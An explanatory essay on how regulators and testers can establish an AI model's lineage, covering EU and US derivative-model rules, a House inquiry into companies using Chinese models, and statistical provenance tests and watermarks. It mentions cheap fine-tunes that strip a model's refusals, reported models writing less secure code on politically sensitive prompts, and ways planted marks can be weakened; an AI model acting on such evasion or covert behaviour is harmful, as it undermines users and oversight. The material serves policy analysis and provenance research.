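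The definition, as Zhou reports it, gives no figure for "substantially". This matters little for fine-tuning or compression, where nearly everything in the product comes from the parent. It matters more for merging, where a restricted model might supply a tenth of the mixture. Distillation is harder still, because AI-written text is now all over the web, and a developer that trains on web pages probably collects some of Qwen's answers unintentionally. Deliberately training on ten million of those answers is a different case, but the finished weights may not show which happened.

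A model can also have ancestors from several countries. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's answers, and Anysphere, an American company, built its coding model Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. If Anthropic is right, Composer 2 has both American and Chinese ancestors. Section 1651 doesn't require weighing one against the other because it counts only ancestors from the ten listed developers, so Composer 2 would probably be a derivative however much work Anysphere did on it.

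A descent test will restrict many harmless products. A version of Qwen fine-tuned to write discharge letters in a hospital's house style is a derivative model, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the letters. Supporters of the test can answer that buyers may not detect a problem that exists. The House committees concluded that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, citing independent researchers who found that some of these models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. If fine-tuned models can inherit such behavior and buyers don't know what to test for, origin is a reasonable substitute for a test. How much of the behavior survives further training is uncertain and may vary by trait.

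Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act on 1 October 2026. According to Zhou, it would bar federal agencies from buying restricted models or software that relies on them. A vendor could then lose federal sales because of a component that one of its suppliers chose.

### Measured capability

A regulator could instead give M and the modified model the same tests, and treat the modified model as new if the results differ by more than a set margin. The European threshold rests on a similar criterion. EU law also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk, regardless of compute, if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

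The result depends on whether the tester measures what a model can do or what it does when asked. Suppose the fine-tuner's 10^22 operations remove M's refusals and nothing else. M could already write an attack on a computer system, so the two models will score about the same if the tester gets past M's refusals. If the tester just types in the request, M will refuse and the modified model will comply. Both results are correct, and the regulator has to choose which kind of difference makes a new model. The loss of refusals matters to someone worried about misuse, but the modified model's abilities still came from M's developer.

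Testers also find only the changes they look for. A fine-tune on a narrow subject, such as one family of industrial controllers, might not change M's scores on general exams. Testing also takes much more work than reading a compute figure or a name, and nobody will run a careful set of hacking tests on every derived model that people upload each day.

Scores are weak evidence of whether one model was derived from another. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's new model could build complete cyber exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This was important information about what Zhipu's customers could do, but it did not establish that one model came from the other, because two developers can reach the same score by different routes.

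The table applies the tests to five changes that somebody might make to M.

| Change to M | Share of compute (EU) | Descent (section 1651, if M's developer were listed) | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune of 10^22 operations that removes refusals | Still M | Derivative | Much the same abilities, very different behaviour |
| Compression to run on cheaper machines | Still M | Derivative | Usually a little weaker |
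| Merge with an unrelated model | Still M, or the other parent | Derivative, if M's part is substantial | Depends on the mixture |
| Further training by another company with 2×10^25 operations | New model | Probably a derivative | Probably different |
| Student trained on M's answers | Probably not a modification of M at all | Derivative, if the answers are a substantial source | May come close to M on the tasks it practised |

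Each test needs information that is hard to get from the product alone. A regulator applying the European threshold has to know how much compute was used to train the original model and how much to modify it, while the Pentagon has to know which models a product was derived from to apply section 1651. In practice, both would start with records that developers and fine-tuners write about their own models.

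### Model cards and declared parents

A model card is a developer's published description of a model, covering details such as its purpose, training data, languages and limits. On Hugging Face, an uploader can also name the base model and mark the new one as a fine-tune, an add-on, a merge or a compressed version. The site uses these entries to draw a family tree, so a visitor can click from a renamed insurance model back to M.

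A declared base model is only the uploader's claim, which may be wrong, and the uploader may also leave the field empty. Small developers have some reason to name a famous parent model because people search for it, while a company that sells a model as its own work has a reason to omit it. Checking the claim requires both sets of weights and the skill to compare them, and Hugging Face does not do this check before accepting an upload.

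The largest study of these declarations, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer et al., 2025), analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the declared parents to build family trees and compare the recorded traits of parents and children. Model cards got shorter from parent to child and more often used templates and automatically generated text. A buyer is therefore likely to learn less from a model's card the further the model is from its original developer.

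They also found that models drift from supporting many languages towards English only. Some of this drift may be in the model cards rather than the models. A fine-tuner who trains on English text may well list only English, although the model can still answer in French. The cards are limited as evidence because uploaders enter what they think is worth recording.

A family tree built from declarations omits any model that was uploaded without a declared parent or never uploaded at all. The trees therefore give a minimum for how much modification goes on, and the missing cases are the ones an investigator would most like to see. For part of its data, *Economies of Open Intelligence* used annotators with a background in computer science, who examined models one by one. They recorded, among other things, whether each was derived from another, what training methods its developer used, and whether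 the training data was fully documented and public. The model cards and the site's own data were not enough, so the annotators also had to read the accompanying papers and code repositories, which a purchasing officer approving a chatbot is unlikely to do.

EU law also requires records that are not public, but it requires the least from the developers and fine-tuners whose records would be most useful. A provider must give the EU's AI Office its technical documentation on request, including details of the training data and compute. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this, and from documenting the model for businesses that build on it, unless the model carries systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training content. A fine-tuner below the one-third threshold has no provider obligations. So even if the developer of an exempt open-weight model and the company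 that fine-tunes it both follow the rules, the authorities may have no technical file from either.

### Licences

Most open-weight models come with a licence, and many of these licences set conditions for derived models. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, requires a company that distributes a model built from Llama 3 to begin the new model's name with "Llama 3". If every company complied, the name would identify the parent. The licence entry on a model card, however, records only which terms the uploader thinks apply. Anyone can compare it with the parent's licence, but only if the uploader has named the parent.

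Laufer and co-authors found that licences drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, or towards copyleft terms, which require people to share modified versions on the same conditions. As they note, this is counter-intuitive, because a fine-tuner generally cannot release others from conditions that the parent's owner imposed, so one would expect restrictions to persist or accumulate. Part of the drift probably comes from uploaders choosing a familiar licence without reading the parent's. We can't tell from the drift how many uploaders broke their licences, since a permissive parent may lawfully have a copyleft child.

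Licences can create another kind of record by requiring users to contact the developer. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, new licences from Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that did so would give the developer its name and perhaps its intended use of the model, information that an ordinary download does not provide. The resulting customer list would include only companies that complied with the licence.

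### Signed model files

A developer can sign its model files so that a recipient can check where they came from. The developer runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string. The developer then signs the list of strings with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the list and that their own files match it.

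A valid signature is the strongest proof among the records, but it shows only that the files are the ones the developer signed, unaltered. It does not show how the developer trained the model or on what data. A developer could validly sign a model it had secretly distilled from M.

Hashes can expose a copy that somebody has only renamed. If a start-up downloads M and ships the files under a new name, anyone who gets hold of them can compute their hashes and see that they match M's. A single step of fine-tuning changes the hashes so completely that they no longer show any link to M. An add-on leaves M's own files unchanged, so their hashes still match and the signature remains valid, even though the unsigned add-on file may remove M's refusals.

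The start-up can also sign its modified model with its own key and include a statement that it made the model from files with M's hashes. This is more useful than a name on a model card because it commits the start-up to an exact version of M and makes a false statement easier to punish. The statement could still be false. To check it, an auditor would need the start-up's training logs and saved intermediate versions, and might have to repeat part of the training. A customer with hosted access has no files to compare, so it cannot even check the signature.

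### Three companies and their Chinese models

The House committees' investigation shows in unusual detail how little such records reveal about models inside commercial products. Two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, published the report on 20 November 2026. The Select Committee's press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), presents it as a warning. But the figures on the three companies come largely from the companies' own documents, written answers and briefings, which makes them more reliable than the chairmen's conclusions.

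According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One drives an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb fine-tuned, summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both are clearly derived models, though a guest asking about a refund could not tell.

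DoorDash engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese developers. The company counted 25 Chinese model families in "non-trivial" use, meaning it had approved them and spent at least $5,000 running each one. DoorDash chose this threshold itself, and a lower one would presumably have produced a higher count. The threshold is a problem for anyone worried about safeguards, because the estimated cost of removing them from Zhipu's model is just under $5,000.

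Composer 2 is the clearest case of hidden lineage. Anysphere, which SpaceX bought earlier in 2026, sold it as the flagship model of its coding tool Cursor but had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The committees found that this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Anysphere sells access to Composer 2 inside its product, so customers could not examine the weights or check a Hugging Face page for a declared parent. Bot Mutiny notes that the committees cite Anysphere's own technical report for the model's origin, so the company did document it, but customers had to know to look for it.

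Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the companies had broken the law, based on a reading of about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. In general, a company doesn't need permission to use a Chinese open-weight model, and it has no general duty to tell its customers that it uses one.

Payment records show very little of this use. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so an economist would find no payments to Alibaba in their accounts. The cost of running the models appears as rented computing, on the same bill as the company's other software. DoorDash could count 25 model families because it knew which models its engineers had deployed, which an outsider could not have worked out from the cloud bill.

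Download counts are a poor measure of use. According to the committees, Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading website for open models. But a company may download a model once and use it 80,000 times a day, while an automated test may download the same file every night and hardly use it. Marketplace figures also leave out some use. According to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, which carries a Reuters report, Chinese models were the three most popular in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models and counts the tokens. Its count leaves out requests that Airbnb handles on its own servers.

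The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose network equipment spread through American telephone companies until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison is right that removal can be hard when nobody knows where the components are, but it is weaker in other ways. The committees themselves accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Many uses of a model can also be switched faster than a telephone company can replace its base stations. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch models in most of its other uses almost immediately.

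The companies have said little in public. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) notes that none of the three immediately responded to a request for comment. Reuters, citing CNBC's account of the House report, said Cursor had told the committees it was considering moving away from Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

Defenders of open weights can draw most of their case from the committees' findings. The models are cheap, businesses can adapt them to their own data, and they perform nearly as well as the best closed models. A business with its own copy of the weights also depends less on the supplier than one with hosted access. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, has suggested that defences built by American developers could reduce the need for government to intervene. The chairmen don't oppose open weights in principle, since their first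 group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. According to Bot Mutiny, the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones.

Critics doubt that buyers will weigh the risks properly on their own. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to get lower initial costs. Cursor's reported plans are some evidence that companies don't always do this, although Cursor told the committees about them while it was under investigation.

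### An AI bill of materials

The committees' 12 recommendations include a standard for model provenance and an "AI bill of materials". The idea comes from software, where a bill of materials lists a program's components so that when someone discovers a flaw in one, users can check whether they are affected. An AI version would list the models behind a product and where they came from.

Suppose the start-up from the first chapter, which fine-tuned M on insurance claims and renamed it, has to give its customers such a document. Some entries would be better evidence than others.

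| Entry | What it proves | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model, with the hashes of its files | Which version of M the start-up claims to have used | Anyone can compare the hashes with M's published files; confirming that the product came from them takes access to its weights |
| Type of change and compute used | How the start-up classifies its own work | An auditor with the training logs and cloud bills |
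| Fine-tuning data | What the start-up claims to have trained on | An auditor with the data and the logs |
| Licence | Which terms the start-up accepts | M's developer, or any lawyer who knows the parent |
| Start-up's signature | That the start-up issued the document and nobody has altered it | Anyone with the start-up's public key |
| Model in use on a given day | Very little, for a hosted product | Whoever runs the servers |

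For hosted products the last entry is the weakest, because a vendor can change models between requests, and a document that was accurate in January might misdescribe the product in March. DoorDash's co-founder has said that one of the company's internal systems sends some of its tasks to Kimi. Anthropic has alleged that Moonshot passed Claude's answers off as Kimi's, which would be a dishonest version of the same arrangement.

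A bill of materials also depends on every supplier in the chain. If M's developer documents nothing, the start-up can name M but cannot state what M was trained on. A Senate amendment proposed in 2025 raised this difficulty. It would have required companies selling AI to the government to certify that no data used in development came from, or passed through, a Chinese military company, and to keep documents sufficient to verify the origin of all their training data (Congressional Record, 2025). A company that trains its own model could attempt this, but one that fine-tunes someone else's would need the original developer's records, and most developers of open-weight models do not publish records in nearly that much detail.

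Still, a certification to a contracting officer has an advantage over a model card, because a company that certifies falsely can lose its contract and perhaps be prosecuted. The government can also ask for records when it has the most leverage. Section 1634 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the same defence bill that contains section 1651, would require large AI contractors to report to the Pentagon how they control access to their models, including the circumstances in which subcontractors, cloud providers and other third parties can get access to the weights. Contractors would also have to report suspected theft of weights and tampering with training data or saved versions of a model.

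That would give the Pentagon a record of who is supposed to have the weights, which a model card does not provide. The provision covers only contractors with at least $100 million in AI contracts whose models come from a developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. A small firm that fine-tunes a Chinese model for a $2 million maintenance system would not have to report anything, so enforcing section 1651 would require another way to find the model.

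For Composer 2, a bill of materials would probably have worked. Anysphere knew what model it had started from, and lying about it would have been risky if customers or the law had required an answer. A bill of materials works much less well when the vendor is willing to lie, and it can't help when the vendor was itself deceived. In those cases a buyer would have to test the model.

### A duty to disclose

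The Trump administration has been considering a simpler requirement. NDTV's report, dated 18 November 2026, cites three people who said the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making American companies, such as Airbnb, disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The aim was to discourage use of the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

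Airbnb could easily publish a list because it chose Qwen and customised it. Companies might respond by switching models, or the public might not care, in which case the government would at least have data on adoption that payments and downloads do not provide. The government would also have entries to add, since Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help visitors search proposed regulations.

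Officials would still have to decide which models count as Chinese, and they would face the same choice between a compute threshold and a descent test. Under a one-third compute threshold, Anysphere might not have to list Composer 2 if it had done enough further training of its own. Under a descent test, Anysphere would have to list it, and perhaps so would every company whose programmers use Cursor. A dental practice that buys appointment software from a reseller that bought the language model from someone else could truthfully post that it knows of no Chinese model in its systems.

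## Testing a model for its origin

The dental practice can only repeat what its supplier told it. If the supplier is lying, or was itself deceived, somebody has to examine the model. A tester can compare the weights of two models, compare their answers to the same prompts, look for a mark that the developer planted, or check whether a seller's service behaves like the model the seller advertises. A tester who has the weights of both models can be almost certain whether they share an origin, but one who can only send prompts gets weaker evidence. Distillation is hard to show with either kind of access.

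Most of these tests produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the two models were unrelated. A p-value of 0.01 means that unrelated models would produce such a result one time in a hundred. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the two models are unrelated.

### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, each with its own row of weights. Before training, the developer fills these rows with random numbers. The order of the units has no meaning, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in a model that began from different random numbers. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights of an existing model, its parent, and usually changes them only a little, so the fifth unit still resembles the fifth unit in the parent.

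*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this. In each layer, a program pairs every row of one model with a row of the other so that the paired rows are as similar as possible overall. It then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. If the models are unrelated, the order is random, but most rows of a fine-tuned model pair with their counterparts in the parent. Ten rows would line up perfectly by chance only once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands. The program then combines the p-values from all the layers.

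The team tried this on 21 open-weight models that share the architecture (the arrangement of layers and units) of a 7-billion-weight Llama model from Meta. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and the test gave negligible p-values for all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's own training, 37.5 percent as many as Llama 2 was trained on. If compute rises in proportion to tokens, an outside company that trained M this much further would cross the EU's one-third threshold, but the weights would still show that the model came from M.

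The team also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French developer Mistral, derives from Llama 2.

These p-values are exact only if the models share an architecture and nobody has tampered with the weights to hide their origin. For other cases, the team designed a second test. Each unit in these models has two sets of weights that work together, so the program pairs up the units of two models twice, once by each set. If the models are related, the two pairings should agree. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores were close to zero on every related pair. On the 141 unrelated pairs, they were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. The test still linked Vicuna to Llama 2, the model it was fine-tuned from, after the team had retrained the main block of units in any one of Vicuna's 32 layers from scratch.

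The second test also works on models of different sizes, so it can be used on compressed models. Meta had said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, or removing parts of it. The test showed which of the larger model's 32 layers had probably gone into the smaller model's 28. Zhu and colleagues also used it to find the layers that StripedHyena shares with a Mistral model. A tester could therefore identify the source of individual layers in a model assembled from several others.

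Training on the same data doesn't seem to make separately trained models look related. The team trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights and compared them at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The p-values looked like those of unrelated models. However, 18 billion tokens is early in a normal training run.

The test does not show whether one model derives from the other or both derive from a third. Suppose a Chinese developer on the list in section 1651 fine-tunes Llama, and an American start-up separately does the same. The test will show that the two products are related, though neither derives from the other. The Pentagon would have to compare both with Llama before drawing any conclusion.

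Two models count as related in this test only if they started from the same random weights, so a distilled model counts as unrelated to its teacher. The Singapore company's student started from its own random weights, so the correct result is that it is independent of M, however many of M's answers it trained on. If the company had instead fine-tuned a Qwen model on M's answers, the weights would show the link to Qwen but not to M.

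The main practical difficulty is getting both sets of weights. The tester can download the suspected parent if it is open-weight, but the developer of a closed model such as M has to run the comparison itself or trust an auditor with the weights. If the suspect model's vendor sells only hosted access, as Anysphere does with Composer 2, the tester needs the vendor's cooperation or a legal power to demand the weights.

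### Asking both models the same questions

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a hosted product. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test in which the tester sends the same short unfinished sentences to the suspect model and its suspected parent, and counts how often their next tokens match. Given "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", one model might continue with "manuscript" and another with "documents". The sentences have to leave some choice, since almost any model would finish "To be or not to" the same way.

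The percentage of agreement means little by itself. In a comparison of pretrained models (trained from scratch, before any fine-tuning), pairs agreed 33 percent of the time on average, but two sizes of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, agreed 64 percent of the time. Neither is a fine-tuned version of the other. The tester therefore needs control models, which resemble the suspected parent but cannot be ancestors of the suspect. The tester reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

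Suppose M's developer thinks that a start-up has fine-tuned M and sold it as its own work. On 1,000 prompts the start-up's product agrees with M 62 percent of the time and with the closest control 48 percent of the time. The standard statistic for comparing two proportions is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here p₁ is 0.62, p₂ is 0.48 and n is 1,000. The difference is 0.14 and the square root is about 0.022, so z is about 6.4. If the product really agreed with M and the control equally often, a gap this large in M's favour would occur about once in ten billion trials.

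With several controls, the tester applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives from running many tests. With ten controls, the smallest of the ten p-values must be at most 0.005, the next at most 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The result usually depends on the closest control, which produces the largest p-value. The suspect has to agree with the suspected parent more often than with that control, by about four percentage points at 1,000 prompts or about two at 3,000.

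As Nikolić and colleagues added prompts, precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, fell, although researchers usually expect more data to make a test more reliable. Part of the explanation is that a longer test can detect a two-point difference, and a difference that small may come from similar training data. Recall, the share of true derivatives that the test finds, rose. On their harder benchmark, which had 383 derived models with fewer than a billion weights each, going from 1,000 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 68 to 77 percent and lowered precision from 94 to 92 percent. With 3,000 prompts, across both of their benchmarks and more than 600 models, precision was 90 to 95 percent and recall 80 to 90 percent.

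Those figures are for a search among many possible parents. When the tester suspects one particular parent, precision is close to 100 percent, because a false match then has to point to that parent. But the team picked the wrong parents at random. In a real dispute, the accuser probably suspects M because the product already resembles it, which would make false matches more likely.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent on one benchmark and below 10 percent on the other, whose models were more varied. If the suspect writes code and none of the controls do, it will look surprisingly close to any coding model. An accuser could produce a convincing but false match, deliberately or not, by leaving out relevant controls.

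### Looking for inherited mistakes

The next-token test can also give different results for the same model because chat products wrap each prompt in extra text, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, avoid much of this problem by asking multiple-choice questions and recording only the option the model chooses, however it phrases its reply.

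The test uses questions that the suspected parent gets wrong. Many models share the right answers, but a shared wrong answer is more distinctive, much as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same strange mistake. From 3,000 exam questions, the program selects 40 on which the parent confidently prefers the same wrong option, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model usually doesn't. It then asks the suspect each question four times, with the options in different orders, and counts how often the suspect repeats the parent's mistake. The tester needs the parent's internal probabilities to choose the questions, but only ordinary answers from the suspect. Checking a suspect took 38 seconds.

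In one example, the parent model was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its fine-tuned chat version gave the same answer as the parent on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, an unrelated model from the same developer, did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the scores were 32 and 21, so most of the improvement came from choosing good questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models in seven lineages. The derived models included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled versions. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs would match by mistake. At that level, the method found 87.8 percent of the related pairs, compared with 19.4 percent for the Nikolić test. In a second experiment, the team varied how it presented the models, for example by adding role-play instructions or documents to the prompt, and the method found 93.5 percent.

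Much of this difference comes from the chat wrapper. When the team sent plain prompts to every model, the Nikolić test was slightly better overall at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, although the new method still found more related pairs at the 1 percent level. The earlier test may therefore work well for someone who can reach a model without the wrapper, but customers of a commercial chatbot usually can't. The team also designed both the method and the benchmark, and the largest model had 14 billion weights, far fewer than the best commercial models probably have.

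### Using the order of the training data

Only the developer of M knows the order in which M was trained on its examples. Developers normally shuffle the examples, and models memorize later ones slightly better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect as a fingerprint, so the developer does not have to insert one. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of M's training examples, and checks whether it tends to be higher for the later ones.

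A model that a rival trained on the same texts, but in a different order, should show no such pattern. Shared training data therefore cannot cause a systematic false match, and the p-value is exact as long as M's developer shuffled the examples properly. The effect is small, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, so the tester needs to run a lot of text through the suspect model. The team used 100,000 tokens for derivatives of one family of models and 5 million for the others.

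The tests gave a p-value of at most about one in a hundred million for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, some of which were averages of several fine-tuned versions. In the three weakest cases, the fine-tuned model had become much worse than its parent at predicting ordinary text. The tests also strongly suggested an error in the documentation of Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model. Its makers had described it as trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its test results matched the order of the text in the version that still contained them.

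Outsiders can check such a result only if the developer discloses its training data and the order in which it was used, which most companies would be reluctant to do. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of this, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer to deposit that list with a third party before any dispute, so that nobody could later accuse the developer of adjusting the order to fit the suspect model.

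The team also tried to recognise a model from its text alone, as an investigator might with posts from a suspicious social media account. The method that used less compute needed several hundred thousand tokens. The other method, which retrains the last part of the model on reshuffled data, gave a median p-value of 0.0014 from 640 tokens with a 7-billion-weight model. In experiments with very small models, this second method stopped working after the model was fine-tuned on about 1 percent as much data as its original training.

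### Planted fingerprints

A developer can also deliberately put a recognisable feature into a model. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier method, usually called instructional fingerprinting, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on a secret random string. To check a suspect model, the developer enters the start of the string and sees whether the model completes it. If the missing part is 20 random digits, a model that has never seen the string has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of guessing it, so a false match is practically impossible. Failure to complete the string is much weaker evidence that the model has a different origin, because further training may have erased the string.

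The developer has to plant the string before releasing the model, so this method doesn't help with models that are already public. The developer also has to reveal the string to prove its case, which makes the fingerprint much less useful against the next suspect.

*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to mark training data with invented facts instead of random strings. The researchers add plausible passages about something that doesn't exist, including its attributes. If the passages described an imaginary Baltic composer, for example, the data's owner could later ask a model where he was born. A false biography is harder to spot when cleaning the data than a random string, because it looks much like a real one. Models remembered the facts better when the passages were longer, more numerous and covered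 more attributes. The method is meant for copyright holders who want to know whether a developer trained on their text, but M's developer could also use it as a fingerprint.

A fine-tuned copy of M could probably still answer questions about the composer. A distilled student could do so only if some of the answers it trained on mentioned him, and the Singapore company's ten million programming answers probably don't.

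### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

A watermark on a model's outputs is better suited to distillation, because the student trains on those outputs. In a common scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into favoured and unfavoured halves at each step, and the model leans towards the favoured half too slightly for a reader to notice. Someone with the key would expect about 100 favoured tokens in 200 tokens of ordinary text, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above the average, which is strong evidence of the watermark.

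A student model trained on watermarked text can learn the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes students that learned to produce detectable watermarks from teachers using three different schemes. The students needed many more examples to learn watermarks that distorted the text less, and they lost the watermark after fine-tuning on normal text. These experiments set out to teach the watermark, so detection was easier than in a real case, where a rival wants only the teacher's skills.

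*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) examines whether a developer can tell that another model was fine-tuned on its model's outputs. The developer could do so with high confidence if the outputs were watermarked, but detection without a watermark was difficult in the most realistic settings. A chapter on the same work in the thesis *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports p-values below one in 100,000 even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked.

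This is the best evidence that a test can show distillation. M's developer could use such a test against the Singapore company only if it was already watermarking M's answers when the company collected them. The result concerns fine-tuning on M's answers, so if a company later trained its student on a lot of other text, there might be much less to detect. I also expect a watermark to be weaker in program code and worked mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing, and these are the answers rivals want most.

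Watermarks don't help much with open-weight models, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out. Determined people can also weaken planted marks of all kinds. And since a student model can learn its teacher's watermark, finding M's watermark in a harmful message doesn't prove that M, rather than one of its students, wrote it.

### Is the seller serving the model it claims?

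Customers sometimes want to check that they received the model they paid for, since a reseller could charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheap or compressed one. In this case the tester looks for differences from the advertised model rather than similarities. Even a closely related version, such as a fine-tuned, merged or compressed one, should fail the test.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of data come from the same source. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the seller and to a trusted copy of the model, because a model may answer differently each time. If the trusted copy starts its answer to a prompt with "Yes" 70 percent of the time and the seller's version does so 40 percent, the tester can be confident after several hundred tries that the two differ. The accompanying dataset contains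 one million answers from five models, including compressed and watermarked versions and versions from commercial services.

Unofficial sellers have already failed tests like this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without the developer's authorisation. The auditors used LLMmap, a tool that recognises models from their answers to selected prompts, and also ran equality tests on three sellers. The equality tests covered eight combinations of seller and model settings, with prompts from four sets of mathematics, science and safety questions. At one seller, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to the mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from OpenAI's own, and LLMmap also found deviations.

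The auditors rejected equality whenever the p-value was below 0.05, so an honest seller would fail about one test in twenty. If they ran all eight combinations on all four sets of questions, one or two of the 32 tests would probably fail even if every seller were honest. Chance is a less likely explanation when two models from the same seller each fail on two sets, especially when a second method supports the same conclusion.

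A model can fail the test even if the seller did not substitute another one. The seller may have added its own instructions to each request or limited the length of answers, or the official model may have changed between the two rounds of testing. A dishonest seller can also pass, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester sent, a limit stated in the audit. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, a test would have missed this if none of its own requests were among them.

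The tester also needs a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it with known settings. For a closed model, the tester needs access to the official service. The Beijing resellers' customers lack that access, though they are the people most likely to receive the wrong model.

### False matches

A small p-value is evidence that the similarity between two models is not due to chance, but it does not show that one was derived from the other. Both may descend from the same parent or have been trained on the same textbooks.

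A shared parent model is the most obvious cause of a misleading match. If one company fine-tunes Llama on medical notes and another fine-tunes it on legal contracts, both products inherit Llama's mistakes, memorized text and arrangement of units. A test that compares only the two products may report a match even though neither was built from the other. Adding Llama to the comparison usually makes the relationship clearer, but testers may not think to do so.

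Shared training data mostly affects tests that compare answers. Zhu and colleagues compared the next-token predictions of several models. The predictions of Code Llama, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on code, were further from Llama 2's than those of two models trained independently on general text. Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that independent models with similar training data can behave more alike than a parent and its derivative.

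Imitation of style is the least reliable sign of a model's origin, though users notice it first. A new model can pick up popular chatbots' favourite phrases from ordinary web pages, and perhaps even give another model's name when asked what it is. Testers can remove phrasing from the comparison by recording only the option a model chooses in a multiple-choice question, but this does not remove opinions or mistakes it learned from the same web pages.

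Fine-tuning is easier to show than distillation because a fine-tuned model starts with everything the parent had. A fine-tuned insurance assistant, for example, still has the parent's odd mistakes, traces of its training order and the arrangement of its units, and nobody has a commercial reason to remove them. A distilled student receives only what appears in the parent's answers. If the rival collected programming exercises from M, the student doesn't pick up M's mistakes about history, and it mixes what it learned from M with text from many other sources. It may then resemble M about as much as a model trained on web pages that contain M's answers.

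The method does well on the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, which includes distilled models, but this shows only that it can find a distilled model's original weights, not its teacher. One of these models is a Mistral model trained on reasoning examples from a DeepSeek model. The benchmark counts it as a relative of Mistral, whose weights it started from, and not of DeepSeek, its teacher.

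The table shows how the main tests cope with modified models.

| Test | What the tester needs | Results on modified models | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs; also traced pruned and borrowed layers | Count as unrelated to the teacher |
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from the suspect, the parent and good controls | Found 80–90% of derived models; 19% in a later test with chat products | May match if the student agrees with the teacher unusually often |
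| Inherited mistakes (Zhang and colleagues) | Parent's probabilities; suspect's answers | Found 88% of fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models together, with 1% false matches | Match the model they started from |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Developer's training order; suspect's answers | Very strong evidence for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models | Any trace is probably faint |
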